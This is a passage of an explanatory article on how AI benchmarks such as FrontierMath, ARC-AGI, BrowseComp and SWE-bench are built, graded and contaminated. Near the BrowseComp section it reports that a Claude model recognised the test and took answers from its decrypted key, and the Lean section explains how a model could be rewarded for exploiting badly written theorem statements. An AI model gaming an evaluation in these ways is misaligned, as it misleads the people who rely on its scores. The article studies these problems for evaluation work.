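| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The audit found faults in 147 of 350 problems, or 42%, more than eight times the rate in the early second reviews. Those reviews probably found fewer faults because few of the reviewers solved the problems from scratch. Doing so takes an expert hours or days, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution instead can easily miss a mistake in it. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems independently, so when their answers differed from the answer key, this was a useful warning of a possible error. Selecting questions that models got wrong had raised the share of wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam, but Epoch's announcement of FrontierMath describes no such filter. This error rate may be normal for problems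 that few people can check.

The audit also casts doubt on an earlier estimate. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and no run succeeded. A wrong answer key would produce the same result, so some of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably flawed rather than too hard.

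Scores rose across the board on the corrected version while the ranking of models stayed similar, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a share q of the problems have keys that reject every correct answer, a model that can solve a share s of sound problems will score about

(1 − q) × s

With q = 0.4, a model that can solve 80% of sound problems scores 48%, and one that can solve 60% scores 36%. After the repair they score 80% and 60%, so the order stays the same but the gap grows from 12 points to 20. The ranking would change only if some models were unusually good at reproducing the authors' mistakes.

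### From 2% to saturation

In December 2024, a month after the first results, OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, though Epoch had not yet verified that score. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%, and in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version. Some of that last increase came from the corrections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98%, or 40 of the 41 problems that remain private.

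In September 2026, Astra solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, told 量子位 that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. GPT-5.4 Pro, by contrast, had solved another problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to that problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

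### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem has no answer key that can leak or contain a mistake. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced a benchmark of such problems, funded by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The pilot had 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Each comes with a program that can check a proposed answer even though nobody knows a correct one. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a particular group, M23. Checking a given polynomial is quick, but no known technique can find one. Other problems require a construction that works for every positive integer. For these, the model submits an algorithm, and the program tries it on large integers for which nobody has a construction. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

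Epoch sells access to the checking programs and has committed to offering everyone the same terms. When someone solves a problem, Epoch removes it, because later models could look up the answer. The benchmark therefore can't give a stable score for comparing models. By late July 2026, Epoch had expanded the benchmark to 50 problems, and AI had solved three, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

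A checking program may also accept an answer that meets its conditions but lacks the idea the mathematician was hoping for. Some problems may have no solution of the required form, although Epoch aimed for problems whose contributors thought a solution was at least 80% likely. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) acknowledges that requiring a concrete object or algorithm excludes many important questions, and that AI may be especially good at the kind that remains.

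### First Proof: experts as graders

Most mathematical research ends in a proof. First Proof, a project led by four mathematicians at American universities, has experts grade proofs directly. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents ten problems that contributors had solved in at most eight pages but not published. An expert refereed each human solution. Contributors also tried their problems on several models through a service that did not retain the data, and no model solved any of the ten. The organisers dropped two other candidates because their answers followed quickly from existing work.

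The organisers dealt with AI companies much more openly than FrontierMath did. Contributors agreed not to work for such companies during the project. The organisers disclosed unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI in the report, and published the problems, all the solutions and the referees' reports.

The organisers ran the tests themselves on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, programs that call models many times to develop and check an answer. The systems produced 39 solutions, which thirty referees graded without knowing which system wrote each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Referees noticed that the systems often explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the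 hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Comparing final answers would have missed this. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the whole batch cost $117, while the most expensive harness, built on the same model, cost $4,799.

First Proof (2026) reported that in the third batch of ten new problems, in October 2026, the best harness solved nine and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Astra's attempt cost $36.

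### Proof checkers as graders and rewards

Expert refereeing is far too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs verdicts on thousands of attempts. A proof checker can provide them. The best-known is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, the model writes a proof, and the software checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It rejects the whole proof if one step fails, so a model can't skip the hard part by citing "standard arguments".

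The Open Problems team decided against using Lean for its pilot because many fields of mathematics lacked the necessary groundwork in Lean, and the team feared that models would exploit bugs in it. Epoch AI did use Lean for a later benchmark, which it presented in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on his list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a fixed list is needed because companies announce their successes and not their failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate.

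In the first runs, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more when Epoch AI gave it more attempts and larger budgets. Every successful attempt on those three cost over $300, so the budget accounts for at least part of the low score. The need to write in Lean accounts for some of it too. An OpenAI model's proof settling Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

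The same checker can supply rewards for training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024), a model that writes Lean proofs, using GRPO, the algorithm described in the first section. The reward was 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 for any other. The training used about 4,500 theorems that the starting model could prove on some attempts but not others. To check a proof, Lean needs only a formal statement of the theorem, not an answer key or a human proof.

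The Lean statement has to be right, because Lean checks only whether the proof establishes what the statement literally claims. Suppose a translator accidentally requires a number n to be both greater than 10 and less than 5. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and Lean will correctly accept a trivial proof. If a translator forgets to exclude n = 0, a model can "disprove" a deep conjecture with a worthless counterexample. On a benchmark, this would count as a breakthrough. In training, it would reward the model for finding badly written statements, a trick it could reuse on other theorems. If the mistake makes a theorem false, every attempt to prove it fails and the model learns nothing.

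Epoch's Erdős benchmark uses Comparator, a checker designed to withstand deliberate cheating, but such a tool has to assume that the statement it is given is the intended one. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an existing Google project, and AI wrote the other 18 under Epoch's direction. Epoch's staff are not Lean experts, and they were still looking for specialists to review them when the benchmark was released.

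## ARC-AGI: puzzles that people solve and models had not met

The ARC-AGI puzzles require almost no knowledge, unlike Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, which are hard because they require knowledge few people have. People with no special training can solve the puzzles, often within minutes. The researcher François Chollet published the first set in 2019. He argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently someone acquires a new skill, so each puzzle follows its own rule that the solver must work out from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the series and runs an annual competition.

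### A puzzle about holes

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, which models usually receive as the digits 0 to 9.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a public puzzle labelled e3721c99. Its input grids contain coloured rectangles with holes, along with other shapes that also have holes. In the output grids, each of the other shapes takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. If the red rectangle has two holes, every shape with two holes becomes red. A solver might first suspect that size or position decides the colour, and drop the idea when an example contradicts it. Counting the holes is easy, but the solver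 also has to realise that the rectangles are a colour key, which was difficult for the models of early 2025.

A program compares the solver's grid with the author's, and the attempt fails if a single cell is wrong. The solver gets two attempts. Because the solver has to fill in hundreds of cells, a lucky guess is far less likely than on a multiple-choice question.

### Testing the puzzles on the public

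Only two people had checked the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 97% and 98%. Chollet and his colleagues later found other weaknesses. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved 20% of the private puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by trying huge numbers of simple programs until one fitted the examples. The organisers also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them. Entrants could learn a little from each score about which changes helped.

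For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the foundation paid 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions, with a $5 bonus for each correct solution. A puzzle entered the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it. Reviewers also looked for pairs of puzzles that one program could solve, and removed the overlap.

When two strangers independently produce the same grid as the puzzle's author, the answer key is very probably right. This check is quick on ARC-AGI, where a successful attempt took a median of 2.2 minutes. It would take an expert hours or days per problem on FrontierMath, and Humanity's Last Exam lacked it for most of its questions.

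The foundation describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each puzzle. But across all the testing, people solved about two-thirds of the grids they attempted.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

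The foundation set up its own studio to make the games. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game has at least six levels, beginning with an easy one that shows how the game works. The developers used automated random play to find levels that a player could win by luck. They judged two games too alike if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Games could not contain letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

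The studio tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, with about ten people per game. A game qualified if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. This is a lenient rule, since a game that only one person in five could finish would still qualify 62% of the time with ten testers. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. In one game, all ten testers finished, but in another only two of 14 did. Across all 25, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

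The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the median among the people who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%. A level score can't exceed 115%, which limits the effect of an unusually short solution. Later levels count for more: in a six-level game the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6. A model that completes only the first level at the human pace therefore gets 1/21 of the marks for that game, or about 5%.

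A score of 100% represents the typical successful player, because people who gave up don't affect the median. The forum post *momom2's shortform* objected that the headline comparison, 100% for people and under 1% for models, followed largely from this definition. The objection is partly right. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which is well below 100% but was still far ahead of any model at launch.

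### Public, semi-private and private sets

Each version has a public set that anyone may study. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set. This sends the puzzles to the developers' servers, so ARC Prize makes developers agree not to retain them and accepts that some may leak over time. The fully private set is for the competition, whose entries run without internet access.

In ARC-AGI-2, human testers' average success rates on the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets were within one percentage point of each other, so a public score was meant to predict a private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games to demonstrate the format and 55 games in each of the semi-private and private sets. Its designers deliberately gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones.

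### From 3% to 95.8%, and from under 1% to 100%

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 reopened the gap between people and models for about a year, and ARC-AGI-3 did so for about six months. The table lists leading scores on the semi-private sets.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3: 3% | |
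| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5: 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6: 92.5% | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6: 95.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% | Claude Fable 5.2: 79%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% |

The May 2025 figure comes from Chollet and colleagues, the December one from ARC Prize, and most of the later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the two November scores on the standard set-up in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026).

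The test software was partly responsible for the low early scores on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's researchers noticed that it discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could still see brief notes it had written, but it had to work out much of the game again each turn. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

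ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface, while a provider adapter uses the developer's own tools for managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% for that model with the adapter, and GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%. The choice of condition can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up, but its 97.7% on ARC Prize's results page is below Astra's 100%. The adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human tests, since people remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

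With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize considers the result a major advance but does not claim it amounts to human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

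### Making more puzzles to train on

Chollet and colleagues describe the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 as intended partly for training models. A few hundred puzzles are too few for training, so competition entrants make more. They write a rule as a short program and run it on many starting grids, which produces both the examples and the answer key with very little effort. Grading is an exact comparison of grids, so such puzzles suit reinforcement learning.

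*ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles and solves them, a checker keeps the correct solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind them. The loop could produce millions of puzzles.

The Nvidia team that won the 2025 competition combined generated puzzles with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters on each new puzzle's examples before answering. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team scored 24% on the private set. A year later the best entry reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

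Training can also teach models a way of working. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose agents write and test programs for the grid puzzles, and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses for the games. Frieder used records of the agents' attempts for further training, including reinforcement learning, but did not train on the test games. On the competition's public leaderboards, the system's best entries scored 87% for ARC-AGI-2 and 76% for ARC-AGI-3.

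Commercial developers seldom reveal whether they train on such puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. ARC Prize concluded that its data were well represented in the model's training, but could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the score. The colour matches are weak evidence of deliberate training, since a model could learn them from public puzzle files and discussions of the puzzles.

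### Does practice spoil the test?

On one view, a high score after extensive practice is weak evidence of how a model handles novelty. A model trained on millions of generated puzzles may have already seen similar combinations of the ideas in a private puzzle, even if nobody leaked it. The close match between the public and private sets of ARC-AGI-2 makes this more likely. The human testers had no such preparation, so equal scores don't imply that the model learns as efficiently as they do. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the independent researcher Vakde excludes large language models and systems trained on masses of generated puzzles when judging whether anyone has solved ARC with little data.

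The opposing view is that learning the format is legitimate preparation. The organisers published training puzzles for that purpose, and people already have years of experience with pictures, puzzles and screens. Each private puzzle still has its own rule, which the solver must find from the examples. The 91.25% entry ran offline on puzzles its makers had never seen, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

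Both views can be right, because they concern different claims. Success on the private puzzles shows that a system can solve new puzzles of this kind, which is a form of generalisation. It doesn't show how the system would cope with a different kind of problem. ARC Prize has become stricter with ARC-AGI-3, whose official leaderboard is meant to exclude systems specially prepared for the games. ARC Prize can control the prompt and the tools, but it can't inspect a closed model's training data.

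The designers' experiments show why they worry about preparation. They hired researchers to build software around a model using three public games, then tested it on the full public set. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. These experiments tested only hand-built software, and a model trained on thousands of varied games might learn something broader.

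A good score on ARC-AGI-2's grids doesn't guarantee a good score on ARC-AGI-3's games. In ARC Prize's results, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small gets 82% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets 84% and 72%. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the models may differ in general ability or in how much they practised either format, and the results page doesn't list the set-up used for each.

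A controlled experiment could test whether practice on generated puzzles teaches a model something general or only raises its ARC score. Researchers would train two copies of a model, one with the generated puzzles and one without, and compare them on private ARC puzzles and on unfamiliar problems in other formats. Controlled studies of format training have been run on other tests.

Another test would sort the private puzzles by their similarity to the practice puzzles. A model that relies on close matches should do much worse on the least similar ones, after adjusting for how hard people find them. ARC Prize could try this with competition winners, who have to publish their solutions. It is harder with commercial models, because the developer has the training data and ARC Prize has the private puzzles.

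Changing the appearance of the puzzles would take less work. ARC Prize could assign different digits to the colours, or replace square cells with hexagons, and check with new testers that people find the puzzles no harder. A large drop in a model's score would then suggest that the model depends on the familiar format.

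## BrowseComp: questions written backwards from the answer

ARC Prize paid hundreds of people to try its puzzles, partly to make sure the answers were right. A question writer can save some of that effort by choosing the answer first, then writing a question that leads to it. OpenAI used this method for BrowseComp, a benchmark released in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions test whether AI agents can find obscure facts on the web. Each answer is short, such as a name or a year, but finding it may take dozens of searches. The BrowseComp paper's first author, Jason Wei, also made the point, described in the first section, that a builder can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance.

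### Building a question from its answer

Suppose a writer picks an invented 1980s novel, *The Heron Year*, and turns three facts about it into clues:

- its author had trained as a vet;
- the artist who painted its cover later designed a postage stamp;
- it lost a regional prize to a book by a former pilot.

The question asks for the title of the 1980s novel that fits all three clues. Someone who has the title can check the clues in a few minutes, but it's not obvious where to start searching without it, because no website lists novels by what their cover artists did next.

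Some invented numbers show how the clues work together. Say there are 50,000 candidate novels. If one in 500 has an author who trained as a vet, 100 remain. If one in 50 of those fits the clue about the stamp, two remain, and if one in 25 fits the clue about the prize, the expected number is 0.08. In general, for N candidates and clues that fit shares p₁, p₂ and so on,

expected number of rival answers = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

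If the clues are independent, the chance that another novel fits all three is therefore about 8%. A fourth clue that fits one novel in ten would cut the risk to below 1%, but it would also give the solver another lead.

BrowseComp's writers added clues to each question until they believed only one answer fitted. According to *LakeQA* (2026), they then made sure that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer. If another person could find it within ten minutes, the writers made the question harder. Existing models also had to fail to answer the question. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) says these models included ChatGPT, with and without web access, and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's search agent.

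The questions are hard for people too. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduced a later benchmark, tested BrowseComp questions on people who could use only web search and had to try for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the questions. Among early AI systems, GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9% and Deep Research 51.5%. Allabadi and colleagues tested an open-source agent and two commercial ones, from Anthropic and Google, on a sample of 60 questions, and none of the agents solved any. They got the open-source agent to solve six (10%), mainly by having it split each question into smaller ones and search for those in turn.

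OpenAI distributes the questions and answers in encrypted files with a canary string, so that they don't end up in training data by accident. This protection is limited, because everyone who runs the test has to decrypt the files and might then publish their contents. Research papers about BrowseComp print sample questions in plain text.

### Why a second answer may exist

A writer can confirm that the intended answer fits every clue, but proving that no other answer fits would require checking every other candidate, and the web has no complete list of them. BrowseComp's difficulty checks don't help, because they count a valid second answer as a failure and keep the question, much as the model filter for Humanity's Last Exam kept questions with wrong answer keys.

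Later researchers found such errors. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) is a version of the benchmark in which agents search a fixed library of documents instead of the live web. While matching questions to documents, its builders found one question whose writer had confused two people with the same name, and others with several valid answers. *FineVerify* (2026) reports errors in 10 of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. A model checked candidate answers clue by clue, and two reviewers had to agree on each error. The true rate in that sample is probably higher, because the reviewers would have missed any error that the model's checks did not reveal.

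### Generating the questions automatically

People wrote the BrowseComp questions by hand, which is too slow for reinforcement learning, but a program can also work backwards from an answer. Several teams use a program to collect facts in a graph, where each point is an entity (a person, place, work or other named thing) and each link is a fact connecting two entities. The program selects part of the graph, hides one entity as the answer, and turns the links into clues.

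*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the Chinese company Alibaba. The system starts with a rare entity from Wikidata, a public database of facts, searches the web for information about it, and links it to related entities in a graph. It then does the same for either a new entity or one it found earlier, until the graph has a set number of links. Because the system sometimes returns to earlier entities, the graph becomes a dense network rather than a single chain.

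The system then samples a small part of the network, writes a question about it, and blurs the details. An exact date becomes a vague period, a founder's name becomes an initial, and a precise market share becomes "less than 1%". Blurring makes each clue fit more candidates, which raises the difficulty and the risk of a second answer. In the invented example, replacing "postage stamp" with "something issued by a government" might raise the share of candidates that fit the clue from one in 50 to one in ten, and the expected number of rival novels from 0.08 to 0.4.

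WebSailor does not guarantee that each question has only one answer. Li and colleagues say that the intended answer always fits the clues, but acknowledge that others may fit too, and that this partly explains why models did poorly on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 47% of them on the first try, compared with 90% of the questions used to train an earlier agent, WebDancer. In training, if a second valid answer goes unnoticed, a model that gives it is marked wrong.

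*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a stricter method. A program follows links between articles in a stored copy of Wikipedia, favouring well-connected subjects so that the chain ends at something recognisable. It drops the whole chain unless it finds a passage stating the connection for every link. The question then runs backwards from the recognisable subject to the obscure one where the chain began.

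To check that the answer is unique, the program lists every entity that fits the final connection, which it can do because the collection is finite. Suppose the answer is a bridge and the final clue is the engineer who designed it. If that engineer designed twelve bridges, the program adds facts that rule out the other eleven, but keeps each fact general enough that it doesn't give the answer away. The program would miss a bridge that isn't in Wikipedia. It then replaces the names of entities along the chain with descriptions taken from their own articles. The easiest questions have two links and no disguised names, and the hardest have six links and four disguised names.

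A question has to pass two more tests before it enters the K2-Horizon training set. A strong model without search must fail all eight attempts, which suggests that memory alone is not enough to answer it. An agent with search must succeed at least once in eight attempts, but not too often in the first four. BrowseComp required only that models fail, whereas this filter also requires evidence that an agent can solve the question.

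Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, choose the clues themselves with uniqueness in mind. They illustrate this with a question about the release year of a film that features three actors. The question identifies each actor only by a role, and the solver has to work out that they are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the sets of films in which each of them appears, then

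C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃ = {*The Dark Knight Rises*}

and the answer is 2012. Chen and colleagues also require that any two clues leave at least two possible answers. Hardy and Caine, for example, both appear in *Inception*, from 2010, so a solver who ignores Oldman can't be sure of the year. This prevents a question from looking long while one or two clues do all the work.

After the program has extended and blurred the clues, two AI agents test the question on the web. One attempts it repeatedly to measure its difficulty. The other tries to solve it and looks for other answers that fit before it sees the intended one. If the question fails, the program can restore a missing detail or weaken an obvious clue, and the agents test it again. Chen and colleagues claim only that the answer is unique among the candidates the agents inspected, because no one can establish more than that on the open web.

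Other systems plan the structure of a question first. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) nests one puzzle inside another, so a solver might have to identify the cover artist from several clues before using her to find the novel. *WebShaper* (2025) describes each question as operations on sets, and an agent then expands the question layer by layer.

### Gains on BrowseComp and elsewhere

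Li and colleagues first trained WebSailor to imitate just over 2,000 successful searches by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 10.5% on BrowseComp, compared with 2.5% for a WebDancer model of the same size. The Bathys models also started by imitating stronger models, then trained on good and bad searches, and then went through reinforcement learning.

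The table compares each system with the model it was built on. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese benchmark of the same type, and Xbench-DeepSearch tests search in Chinese. The two teams used different editions of Xbench-DeepSearch, so each system's score in that column can be compared only with the score of the model it was built on.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
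| Qwen-2.5-32B with search tools | 0.1% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| WebSailor-32B | 10.5% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with search tools | 52.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Bathys 27B | 80.5% | 78.2% | 75.0% |

The generated questions account for only part of these gains. Bathys checked its own work during the test and tried again if it found a problem. Without these checks and retries, it scored 65% on a fixed sample of 200 BrowseComp questions after the imitation stage and 75.5% after reinforcement learning. The ablation experiments compare training algorithms, not sets of questions, so they can't show how much the backward construction contributed. K2-Horizon's scores can't show this either, because its training data included many other kinds of task.

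The gains on Chinese benchmarks show that the models learned more than the wording of BrowseComp. But all three benchmarks in the table consist of questions with short answers that take a long search to find, so results on less similar tests are more informative. Those results are mixed. On GAIA, which tests a wider range of tool use, WebSailor's largest model scored 55.4%, only about four points ahead of the best WebDancer model. Li and colleagues attribute the narrow lead to the many GAIA tasks that need calculation. On Seal-0, which contains questions for which web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results, reinforcement learning raised Bathys 27B's score from 50% to 62%, but it also lowered the model's BrowseComp-ZH score by about four points.

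These results suggest that the training improves searching somewhat, at least for facts with one short answer. They provide little evidence about research that ends in a comparison or a judgement. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues note that realistic tasks beyond "entity-centric web questions" remain hard to generate. Their system uses a collection of documents to build both the questions and a simulated web to search. Agents trained on the simulated web did as well as agents trained on the live web, and spent far less time waiting for search results.

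### Searching, or checking a guess

A model may also solve a BrowseComp question by guessing the answer from memory and using the web to confirm it. The *LiveBrowseComp* team tested this by removing the search tools. With four tries per question, MiniMax M2.5 still got 44.5% of BrowseComp questions right at least once, and most of the other models got between 20% and 26%. The team also traced the agents' search terms and found that, for every model they examined, more than half of the searches used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a page it had found.

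In another experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus library and let agents search the rest. Agents solved an average of 6% of the questions, compared with 26% without any search. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. That is plausible, but some of the remaining documents only looked relevant, and it may be reasonable for an agent to drop a guess after finding no support for it.

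*LiveBrowseComp* itself gives stronger evidence. Its 335 questions each depend on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built, so models are very unlikely to know the answers already. All 11 models scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored 28–43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp, a drop of 14 to 36 points per model. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones, so the new answers are probably not much harder to find.

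The ranking of the models also changed. GLM 5.1 led DeepSeek v3.2 by 17 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by four on the new questions. A BrowseComp score therefore reflects what a model knows as well as how well it searches. The 11 models did not include WebSailor or Bathys, and testing them on recent facts would show more clearly whether training on generated questions teaches a model to search. K2-Horizon's rule removes questions that a model can answer from memory, but the model may still use what it remembers to suggest candidate answers.

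### Answers on the live web

An agent with access to the live web may also find the test itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of leakage: a search may lead to pages about the benchmark, to the source or text of the question without its answer, or to the question and answer together. They studied medical questions, many of them from exams that preparation websites reproduce. On one older benchmark, MedMCQA, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. Across the six benchmarks they examined, leaks raised scores by up to 4%. BrowseComp's encryption should make such copies rarer, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much BrowseComp leaks.

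Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp scores were small. In 2026, it used an improved detection method and flagged 11 questions that its Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways while running as several cooperating agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved five of them again, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Opus 4.6 also identified the test as BrowseComp while taking it and got answers from the key.

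Testers can reduce leaks by filtering what an agent sees. Chen and colleagues did this for Bathys by blocking Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, along with any search or page that contained the benchmark's identifiers or closely reproduced a question. A filter can still miss a paraphrase or a copy on an unfamiliar site. The fixed library of BrowseComp-Plus is safer and gives every agent the same pages, but it can't cover everything, so its builders had to remove 42 questions that depended on distances in Google Maps.

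Scores on BrowseComp are now so high that small faults matter. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first with 92.2%, a score from July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra second. Another published comparison gives Sol 90.4% and Claude Opus 5 90.8%. The 1.8-point difference between Sol's two scores is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the two models in that comparison. Scores also depend on the search tool. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, tested Opus 5 with several search services and reached 89.0% with the best one. If about 5% of the questions are faulty, as in the *FineVerify* sample, the practical ceiling is around 95%, and the leading models are within a few points of it.

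## SWE-bench: coding tasks taken from public repositories

BrowseComp's writers choose an answer and then invent a question that leads to it. Both already exist in public software projects. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, users report bugs, and developers fix them and often add tests to confirm the fix. SWE-bench, released in October 2023 by researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago, turns these records into coding tasks. The paper *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the largely automatic pipeline that produced the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. The date bug in the first section is an invented task of the same kind.

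### From a bug report to a task

A project on GitHub keeps its code in a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a public report that others can comment on. A developer with a solution submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge into the code if they accept it. Developers often name the issue in the pull request, in a phrase such as "fixes #24", so a program can match the two.

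Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file, which left 11,407. The pipeline then processed each of these as follows:

1. It restored the repository to its state just before the pull request.
2. It took the prompt from the text of the issue, leaving out any comments posted after the developer's first code submission, since they might give the solution away.
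3. It divided the pull request by file name. Changes to test files became the hidden tests, and all other changes became the reference solution.
4. It installed the old code, ran the hidden tests, added the reference solution and ran the tests again.

As in the date bug example, some of the hidden tests must go from failing to passing (fail-to-pass tests), and the others must keep passing (pass-to-pass tests). Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test.

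The researchers eliminated most of the candidates by running the old code. Old software often needs old versions of Python and its libraries, so they set up an environment by hand for each release of each project. They dropped any pull request whose code would not install or run, and any that did not make at least one failing test pass. About 2.5% of the original pull requests remained. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 850 of the 2,294 tasks.

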